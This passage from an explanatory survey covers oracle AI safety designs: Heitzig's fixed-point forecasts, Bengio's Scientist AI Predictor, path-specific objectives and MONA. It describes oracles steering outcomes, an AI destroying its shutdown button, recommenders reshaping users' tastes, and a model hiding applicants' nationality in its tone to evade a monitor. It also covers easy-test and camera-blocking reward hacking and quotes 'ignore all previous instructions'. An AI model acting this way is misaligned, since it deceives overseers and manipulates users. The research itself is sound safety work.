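The most practical difficulty is describing the actions in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. The predictor can nudge her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her lunch, because the listed actions don't specify the dish. She could instead list every dish at every restaurant. Even with a million meals, she could find the best one with 20 comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half. But no list removes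 a forecast's direct effect on her mood, or a patient's reaction to hearing that a drug will probably fail.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

Many forecasts reach the public without leading to any single decision, so nobody can list the possible responses. The oracle may then have several self-consistent answers. Heitzig rejects forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them, and thinks people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. He worries that choosing between self-consistent answers gives the oracle discretion, which a capable system might learn to use for its own ends.

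In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also see the answer. An answer of 0.1 would discourage everyone enough to make it correct, while 0.9 would attract enough money and effort to make that correct instead. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable. If people responded to a slightly lower forecast and the oracle kept updating, its answers would fall to 0.1, and from a slightly higher forecast they would rise to 0.9. An oracle that picked any of these numbers would be deciding the company's future for reasons not given in the question.

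Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. A simple rule would require only that the actual chance lie in the set once the oracle has announced it. But the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have a choice. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

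He therefore uses a stricter test. The founder might take only part of the answer seriously, such as its lowest value, or ignore it altogether, so the set must contain every chance that could result from her acting on some part of it, and nothing else. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set with this property always exists. The oracle reports that set, which mathematicians call the least fixed point.

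The oracle can build this set from nothing. It starts with the chance of success if it refuses to answer, which is 0.4 in the example. It then calculates the chance of success if the founder read "0.4", which is about 0.31. Next it considers every answer she could extract from those two numbers, adds the results to the set, and repeats the process until nothing new appears. If the results approach a value without reaching it, the oracle includes that value too.

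For the startup, this produces nearly every probability from 0.10 to about 0.26, and isolated values between there and 0.40. The set includes 0.1 but not the optimistic values of 0.8 and 0.9, because the baseline of 0.4 is below the tipping point at 0.8 and repeated announcements drift downwards.

Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule. It starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent values, and reports the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. The oracle has no discretion under either rule, but its designers must choose between a narrower range that omits the startup's best prospects and a wider one that is much less informative.

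The first rule gives a simple answer if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, a higher forecast never lowers the actual chance, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number within it. The reported range then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that repeated forecasts would approach. If the bank in the earlier example has a 20% chance of a run when the oracle makes no forecast, the oracle reports "between 0.2 and 0.4". If a forecast has no influence, the range is a single probability.

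To apply either rule, the oracle must estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives. Heitzig proposes that one network predict the reactions and a separate search compute the set, so that training rewards the network only for accuracy. He suggests the same method for the part of the Scientist AI design that selects among self-consistent answers. But only the estimate for the answer people actually receive can be checked against what happens. If the network's other estimates were wrong, the search would follow the rule and still report the wrong set. Heitzig leaves open how to make those estimates.

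The answer still influences the outcome when the oracle has no choice about what to announce, and he does not claim otherwise. In his model of the startup, the founder responds to the middle of the range she hears, and uncertainty pulls the result back towards 0.4. When the oracle announces the wide range from 0.10 to 0.90, her chance of success is about 41%. The same formula gives about 22% if it announces the smaller set, whose values run from 0.10 to 0.40. The designers' choice of rule can therefore nearly double her chance of success.

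## The Scientist AI Predictor: training without regard to consequences

Heitzig's fixed rules stop an oracle from choosing between self-consistent answers. Another approach is to train an oracle that has no preference about which answer comes true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI with this aim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify how developers would have to train the Predictor and argue that this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

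Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain an AI that already had goals. BoMAI, for instance, seeks reward, and the sealed room keeps it from using the outside world to get more. Bengio and colleagues want a system that never develops preferences about what happens. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A box limits only the affordances. Scientist AI is an attempt to limit goal-directedness as well, while intelligence grows. If it succeeds, a flaw in the box matters less, because the system has no goal that would lead it to look for one.

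Bengio and colleagues think today's language models pick up unintended goals in two ways. They learn to imitate human writing, including the writing of people who want to survive, persuade or deceive. Developers then train them on human approval, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader. The Predictor's training data should prevent the first problem, and its training rules should prevent the second. It would still have to predict dishonest people, but it could do so without deceiving anyone, just as a detective can work out how a swindler will trick his next victim.

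### Separating "X is true" from "somebody said X"

Before training, software would rewrite every source as a list of statements, a step called contextualisation. It would record measurements, results of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as something a certain person or organisation said at a certain time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a particular date, but leave open whether the product is safe.

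The Predictor answers such questions by approximating a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that someone would reach by starting from a reasonable prior and updating it correctly on all the evidence. Suppose the product is a kettle, and 30% of similar kettles are safe. The company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. After reading the company's statement, the probability that the kettle is safe should be

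(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.31.

The company's statement that the kettle is safe hardly matters, because the company would probably have said so even if the kettle were unsafe. Suppose an independent laboratory passes 90% of safe kettles and 10% of unsafe ones. If it then passes this kettle, the probability that the kettle is safe rises to about 80%. A language model that continued the company's brochure would write that the kettle is safe in either case.

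Most of the data would consist of claims, so the Predictor needs a way to learn about the facts behind them. A second network, the Explainer, suggests explanations for each record. If the record is that somebody claimed X, one explanation must be that X is true. The Predictor estimates the probability of each explanation, and training improves these estimates according to how well they account for the data. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor facts as explanations because one fact can account for many records. For example, the fact that smoking causes cancer helps explain thousands of articles by people who never met.

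*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) supports part of this expectation. It proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict text. For example, a model that recognises as false a writer's claim that the moon landing was faked can better predict that the same writer will call the Earth flat. But in the simplified setting that the researchers analysed, "true" means whatever claim about a subject appears most often in the training data. A predictor that learned this version of truth would repeat popular mistakes. To avoid this, the Predictor would have to give measurements and reliable sources more weight than repetition.

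Bengio and colleagues say what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model because it would already have learned to imitate people, so developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch.

### What the guardrail releases

People would not receive the Predictor's answers directly. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, passes it the question and decides what to do with the answer. First the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system says nothing. This check is the guardrail. Write r for the first probability and w for the second. The guardrail calculates the increase in the logarithm of the odds,

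ln[r / (1 − r)] − ln[w / (1 − w)],

and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit that the designers have set.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold refuses to answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

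Comparing odds can let through large increases in risk when harm is already likely. If the guardrail blocks only answers that at least double the odds of harm, it blocks one that raises the probability from 1% to 2% but releases one that raises it from 40% to 55%. Withholding an answer can also cause harm. If a hospital asks whether two drugs are dangerous together and gets no reply, a patient may die. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that other situations need separate analysis.

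The guardrail is meant to take consequences into account. The design moves any preference about outcomes out of the trained network, where it would be hard to find, and into code that people can read and audit. But the guardrail still relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so if the Predictor wrongly estimates that its own answer is harmless, the scaffold will release it.

### One training signal allowed and one forbidden

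Training is consequence-invariant when the effects of releasing a prediction play no part in selecting or rewarding the predictor. Bengio and colleagues apply this condition to the score that training optimizes, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions. The condition covers predicted and hoped-for effects as well as actual ones.

In the earlier example, savers may rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and announcing a probability p of a run makes the actual probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Developers may train the Predictor to answer "How likely is a run if the system announces 60%?" The correct answer is 50%, and they may correct the Predictor if its answer differs from the number that fixed records of past bank runs support. Although the question is about consequences, this training does not reward the Predictor for causing them.

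The developers may not release two versions for a year and keep the one whose published forecasts were more accurate. That test would favour a version that always announced 0, the best-scoring forecast in this example. They may add the year's events to the data for a later Predictor, as ordinary records of what happened, but may not use them to decide which version to keep. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the products that work best for their customers.

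Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on whether training would treat two predictors differently if somebody swapped equally likely futures. They illustrate it with a point that moves along a numbered line, starting at 0. At each step, the probability of moving right equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the point towards 5 without making a false forecast, by announcing 75% whenever the point was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

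If someone swapped left and right, the same predictor would steer towards −5. A predictor that satisfies the formal definition must treat the two directions alike, so it can't favour 5 over −5. But it could still steer the point towards 0, which stays in the same place after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open exactly how the formal definition relates to the simpler rule against rewarding consequences.

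Their requirement applies to the training, so a particular predictor may still be biased by chance. The safety argument therefore has to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by chance.

### The safety bound

The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the probability of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The limit covers the whole period of use because many small risks can add up.

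During training, each predictor has a loss, which measures how far its answers are from the ideal posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow ranges of loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these ranges before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a range. At every stage of training,

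probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Within each range, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average across the ranges, so it is also at most C × R.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the bound works.

| Loss | Dangerous predictors per billion before training | Factor by which training increases their share | Dangerous predictors per billion after training |
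|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Low | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Multiplying the largest share before training, 5 per billion, by the largest factor, 1,000, gives a bound of 5,000 per billion, or one in 200,000. The actual probability is lower, at most 2,000 per billion, because the highest share and the highest factor occur at different levels of loss. If the largest factor were 200 million, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

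Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the disasters they consider require many errors that fit together. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, to seriously harm them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

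R depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors had learned that a reply in a warm tone is always safe. Those predictors might approve all 10,000 harmful replies because of that one mistake, and R would then be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous. They think it would usually conflict with other things the Predictor had learned and so raise its loss, but they haven't measured how often it would occur.

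They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards danger. Training could increase the dangerous share only by accident, through some feature that dangerous predictors happen to have in common. This is reasonable, but even if the accidental effect on each error is small, the combined effect across 10,000 errors could be large.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, which could prove that R is large but not that it is small. As with Armstrong's spot checks of an oracle's answers, finding no dangerous predictors in a sample can only put an upper limit on their share. To support the table's figure of 5 per billion, testers would need to examine about 600 million random predictors in one loss range and find none dangerous. Random networks hardly ever predict well, so the low-loss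 predictors that matter most would be the hardest to collect.

Bengio and colleagues also make the untested assumptions that the Predictor will understand statements as people intend them, that it will approach the posterior with enough computing, and that the posterior would be safe with a guardrail. Someone who doubts that C is small can still rely on a simpler result that needs only these assumptions. If the Predictor eventually matches a safe posterior, it will be safe too. But this result does not cover a Predictor whose developers stop training early, as they always must.

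### Harms outside the argument

The bound concerns harm from hidden goals or similarly coordinated errors in the Predictor. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse correct answers. It also leaves out hostile questions, data selected to produce harmful predictions, agents built around the Predictor, and several Predictors that affect one another.

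The definition of "dangerous" is also limited because it uses the ideal posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, the posterior may rate a recipe for it as harmless, and a Predictor that released the recipe would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave people to choose which events count as harmful, and remark that a definition of harm that could withstand determined attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

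LawZero is more hopeful that the Predictor can resist some hostile questions, such as those containing "ignore all previous instructions". Those words would enter the system only as a record that somebody had written them, and the Predictor isn't trained to follow instructions. This defence fails if an attacker can fool the software that contextualises the text.

### Whether indifference would emerge

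A predictor that has no reason to steer events may still learn to do so. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data. None of its predictions affected those events, so the data can't show how it should behave when its predictions do have effects. It might report its honest estimate, choose the prediction that will score best once announced, or try to raise its total score over time by steering people towards asking many easy questions. All three could do equally well on the historical data.

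Rubi and Johannes conclude that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions is "unlikely to arise by default", and that nobody knows how to make it more likely. But they also give a reason for optimism: training may favour an honest oracle because its method is simpler. An honest oracle only has to estimate the probabilities, whereas an oracle that maximises its score must also work out what to announce, which doesn't improve its score in training. An honest oracle would also have no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another.

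In theory, the Predictor's training rules out this ambiguity, because its loss is zero only if it matches the posterior on every permitted question, including questions about the effects of its own announcements. Bengio and colleagues also suggest staging small experiments in which predictions influence events, and adding the results to the data. But nobody knows the posterior's answers, so real training has to rely on the available records and on checking that the Predictor's answers are consistent with one another. Two predictors could pass all these checks and still behave differently in a situation that no record resembles. Consequence-invariant training removes a reason for a predictor to learn to steer, but it could still learn to by accident.

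The Predictor might also develop a hidden goal and give honest answers until it had a chance to pursue that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in many situations at once, and they expect predictors like this to be rare at every level of loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The argument about rarity would fail if the abilities that make a network good at prediction also tended to give it goals, because dangerous predictors would then be common at low losses, where successful training ends.

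A related worry is that the best explanation of the data might involve a malicious agent, like the simulated inhabitants in Dai's objection to BoMAI. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor can model such an agent without becoming one. If it assigned the explanation a substantial probability, it would also predict that the agent would cause harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. People could find the agent by asking the Predictor to explain its data.

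This assumes that what the Predictor has learned can be put into words. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a system to reveal its knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it must state its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor then estimates whether each one is true. But if a network had learned to recognise a coming cyberattack from a pattern that no sentence describes, the Explainer could not mention the pattern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have solved only part of this problem, but argue that the safety bound does not require a full solution, since hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to the coordinated errors that the bound covers.

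### Agents built around the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues argue that the scaffold can run experiments, search databases and use tools. This is their reply to critics who doubt that a system which only predicts could compete with one that does these things. The Predictor may use the results to improve its answer, but training must not reward it for the effects its requests have on the world.

Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that plans to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with limits that people have set. Because the scaffold may contain an ordinary AI agent with goals, Lu and Bengio recommend further protection, including restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't influence.

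An agent is more likely to get a harmful plan past the guardrail than a person with a single question, because it can make many attempts. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If the mistakes were independent, an agent that tried 1,000 different harmful plans would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This can happen even if the Predictor is entirely honest and the agent doesn't intend to deceive the guardrail, but just keeps revising its plan until something passes.

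### Work so far

Bengio and colleagues report no implementation of the Predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate core components at scale using computing resources donated by the chip company NVIDIA. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that researchers were still building the system.

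LawZero's list of research in late November included one experimental paper, which tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

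The experiment is relevant to the worry about hidden goals, though it did not test whether the Predictor's design works. A network that could detect dropout might be able to tell when it was in training, even if the data gave no clue, and behave differently after training.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct test that would not require building a Predictor from scratch. Developers could train an existing language model further on contextualised data with the Predictor's objective, and see whether it became safer and reasoned more accurately. LawZero's list did not yet include such a comparison.

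## Path-specific objectives: counting influence only along intended routes

Bengio and colleagues' training rules ignore every effect of releasing a prediction. That does not suit a system meant to have an effect, such as a film recommender, which is useful only if people watch and enjoy what it suggests. A path-specific objective counts an action's effect on reward only along chosen causal routes. The recommender could then earn reward by finding films that suit a viewer's taste, but not by changing her taste to make her easier to please.

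### Ignoring one channel

Taylor and Olah's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) describes an AI that maximises a quantity while ignoring its influence through one chosen variable. In the paper's example, the variable is whether anyone presses a shutdown button. If nobody does, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody does, its utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and then shutting down, and 0 for making paperclips.

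Let q be the chance that somebody presses the button, given how the AI usually behaves. The AI scores each action as if its present choice could not change q.

| Action | Button | Actual utility | Score with q held fixed | Score if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10q | 5 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The AI presses it | 5 | 5q | 2.5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 0 | 10(1 − q) | 5 |
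| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 9(1 − q) | 4.5 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. With q held fixed, destroying the button never scores better than making 10 paperclips, because the AI gets no credit for keeping the button unpressed. But if the AI always made paperclips, q would be 1 and shutting down would score higher. If it always shut down, q would be 0 and making paperclips would score higher. The only consistent policy is to choose between making paperclips and shutting down with a fair coin.

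This AI leaves the button alone, but its actual utility is 0 whichever way the coin falls. Taylor and Olah also consider a ten-step game in which people press the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. Some of the optimal policies keep making paperclips after that, and Taylor and Olah found no satisfactory rule to prevent it.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) suggests taking q from a separate default policy instead of the AI's own behaviour. This avoids the search for a consistent q, but the default may be misleading. If nobody would press the button under the default policy, the AI is certain that nobody will press it now and uses no resources to check whether anyone will.

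A commenter later found another flaw. The AI could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to press the button if the ticket loses. It would then infer that if the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won. This mistakenly treats the button as evidence about the lottery. If somebody instead set the button to "unpressed" directly, the ticket would still probably lose. Later versions of the method use this kind of intervention to hold the variable fixed.

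### Delicate state and the incentive to control it

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the idea to delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's political views are an example, because people disagree about which views are best and many would think it wrong for a company to rank them. Sometimes the law forbids the reward. For example, rewarding a trading program for moving a share price would amount to market manipulation. If the delicate state is the machine that stores the reward, an agent that tampers with it may also erase the penalty for tampering.

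The aim is to remove the agent's instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. *Agent Incentives* defines this incentive by comparing two cases. In one, the agent takes its best action. In the other, it takes the same action, but a variable X has the value it would have had under some different decision, d. The agent has the incentive if the expected utility differs between the two cases for every optimal policy:

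E(U with X set to X_d) ≠ E(U).

Such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the action through X to the reward. For a recommender that earns reward for clicks, the chain is

posts → user's opinions → clicks.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks. A separate model predicts what the user would have clicked on with her original opinions, so changing her opinions no longer affects the reward.

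A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) shows how this can help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a reader leaves the first time she does not click. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She has only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every panda post after it.

| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with her original opinions |
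|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises clicks shows the user pandas, while one that maximises predicted clicks shows her cats and gets about half as many clicks.

### Scoring an action against a default

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this to agents that act over many steps. To choose an action:

1. The designers pick a default action, ā.
2. They work out what the delicate state would be, now and later, if the agent took the default action. Call this Z_ā.
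3. They hold the delicate state at Z_ā, whatever the agent actually does.
4. They calculate the reward for each available action, a, in this modified world. The agent takes the action with the highest reward.

Write U(a, z) for the reward from action a when the delicate state is z. An ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the delicate state that its action would really produce. The path-specific agent maximises

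E[U(a, Z_ā)].

Strictly, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the expected reward of the default action. The subtracted term is the same for every action a, so it does not change which action is best.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can go the long way or take a short path beside a river, where a person is standing in the way.

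| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10 |
| Barge | Reward 0; the person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and gets 10. In a modified world where the person's position is fixed at "on the path", the short path stays blocked even if the agent barges. Barging gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way and gets 1.

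If the person falls in by accident, the agent starts its calculation from the new position and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by mistake and then deliberately took the short path, and its average reward was 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for barging, its average would be 0.9, while the ordinary agent's would be −1.

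In a case this simple, the designers could just have added the penalty. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write a suitable penalty. Although it removes the agent's reason to push the person in, it doesn't give the agent a reason to pull the person out.

### A simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news service that other researchers had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a neural network picks articles for a sample of users and scores a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and more likely to return. All users become slightly more interested in the type of article they have just seen.

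Several networks run at once, and every ten steps copies of the best replace the worst. This selection rewards networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, since they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. They changed the score used for selection so that it assumed default preferences, and tried three ways of setting them:

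- **Fixed state:** users keep the preferences they started with.
- **Policy baseline:** a simulation works out how preferences would have changed if the service had recommended articles at random.
- **State baseline:** each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step.

Across 100 random seeds, all three remedies reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, left the change in loyalty about the same, and added less than 15% to training time. An older remedy, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step, worked well at first, but it also made the networks more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted further.

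Some drift remained under every method, even with completely random recommendations. The simulated users always come to like what they see, and an accurate network repeatedly shows them the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing users' tastes, but a network could still change them by accurately recommending what users already like. Because the researchers programmed the users to come to like what they see, we can't infer from this experiment how much drift would remain in real people.

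### An oracle that may inform but not win trust

An oracle's answer can change what its reader knows, what she wants and how much she trusts the oracle. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows that a counterfactual oracle gets no credit for any of these effects. A path-specific oracle could get credit for what the reader learns but not for changes in her preferences or trust.

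Suppose a householder asks an oracle whether to install a heat pump, and a year later rates the advice out of 10. Her rating depends on how well her decision turned out and on how much she trusts the oracle. The oracle can give a plain answer or a flattering one that is slightly less informative. By default she would read a government leaflet instead, and her trust in the oracle would add 1 point to her rating.

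| Answer | Points from her decision | Points from trust | Actual rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Flattering | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

An oracle that maximises her rating flatters her, while the path-specific oracle gives the plain answer.

The table leaves out any effect of trust on the points from her decision, but people learn little from a source they do not believe. If the designers fix her trust low, even the best answer will hardly change her decision in the modified world, so the oracle earns almost nothing for informing her. If they fix it high, she would believe a bare "yes" in that world, so the oracle has no reason to show its evidence.

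Trust can also be a kind of knowledge. If the oracle's last ten answers were right, the user has learned that it is reliable. If designers classify this as trust, the oracle gets no credit for earning it, but if they classify it as knowledge, the oracle can gain by impressing the user.

Preferences often depend on facts. Someone who asks an oracle how a chicken farm works may stop wanting to eat chicken once she hears the answer. The method cuts the arrow from what she learns to what she wants, so it scores the answer as if she knew all about the farm and still wanted chicken. If an answer's most valuable effect is to change what someone wants, the oracle gets no credit for that effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

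### Worlds that nobody can observe

To score an action, the designers must know what would happen if the agent took it while the delicate state developed as it would have under the default. Experiments can show this for effects within a single time step, but not in general for effects over several steps.

In the news service example, a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, so she returns more often. Her visits lead to more clicks, which should count, but they also expose her to more articles that change her preferences, and that influence should be excluded. The calculation must therefore treat her as more loyal when counting clicks but not when determining her preferences. No real user can be in both states at once, so no experiment can measure the result. Designers can calculate it in a simulation or by making stronger assumptions. Even a poor estimate of her default preferences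 removes the incentive to change them, provided the estimate does not depend on what the agent does, but the agent may then choose badly.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a related problem with an example from mobile games. A company's matching program pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To stop this, the designers score the program on what the player would buy if his ranking of the weapons had not changed.

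This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and an equally good but flashier and more expensive sword. Watching either one teaches the player the same skills, so only his ranking differs. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace, which is just as good but requires different skills.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking afterwards | Skills he starts to learn | What he buys |
|---|---|---|---|
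| Longsword | Equal | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Prefers the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, with his ranking held fixed | Equal | Mace | Unknown |

The program has no data on players like the one in the last row. It may learn that players buy the weapon they rank higher, or the cheaper one if they rank them equally. It then predicts that he will buy the longsword, and has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace. But it may instead learn that players buy the weapon they have started learning to use. That rule fits the data just as well and predicts that he will buy the mace, so the program behaves exactly as if nobody had changed its objective. If a few players match the last row, they may be unusual people, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the program would choose everyone's opponents based on how those few behave.

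The same thing could happen with the heat pump. A persuasive explanation usually increases both the reader's knowledge and her trust, so the data may not show which one changed her decision.

Some of the researchers whose proposal Armstrong and Gorman criticised agreed that an agent could still influence a variable as a side effect. They adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that it excluded such effects. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent could learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. The original paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, had warned that an incentive to control one variable might lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

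One commenter suggested holding the player's skills fixed too. The designers could go on to fix every other variable that affects purchases, but the program would gradually lose its ability to increase sales. The commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

### The stability condition

Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

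They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe how this could fail. If the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise him, a recommender designed only to interest him will radicalise him anyway. And if every post on a site changes opinions, any recommender will change them.

Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem and point out that several earlier methods needed the same assumption without stating it. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments do not settle whether opinions are stable in this sense, because the AI models in them were trying to persuade.

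### MONA: leaving out the agent's own later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, exclude every route that runs through the agent's own later steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it for

immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. As in BoMAI's sealed room, later events cannot add to the reward, but here the overseer's foresight still lets the agent learn to prepare for them. The agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has one to win the overseer's approval now. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks as a special case of MONA.

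The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want. In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

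With ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, which read every word of its summary, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, the only channel between the two steps. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.

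MONA scored the two steps separately, so the model earned no reward in the first step for its effect on the second. The model's decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change the decisions. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

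The result depends on how approval is decided. The researchers tried approving each summary according to how well a second, frozen model decided the loan after reading it. The model writing the summaries again learned to encode nationality, because doing so improved the outcome. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing its results.

This limits what the agent can learn. AlphaGo once played a brilliant Go move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also does not address harm from a single step, such as a flattering answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

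### Work in 2026

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reuses another of MONA's test environments, a small grid where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice.

In the data released with MONA, agents with ordinary training cheated in this way 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple programs trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. His best agent did not cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

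Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His results therefore don't show whether an imperfect overseer can train an agent that is both competent and honest.

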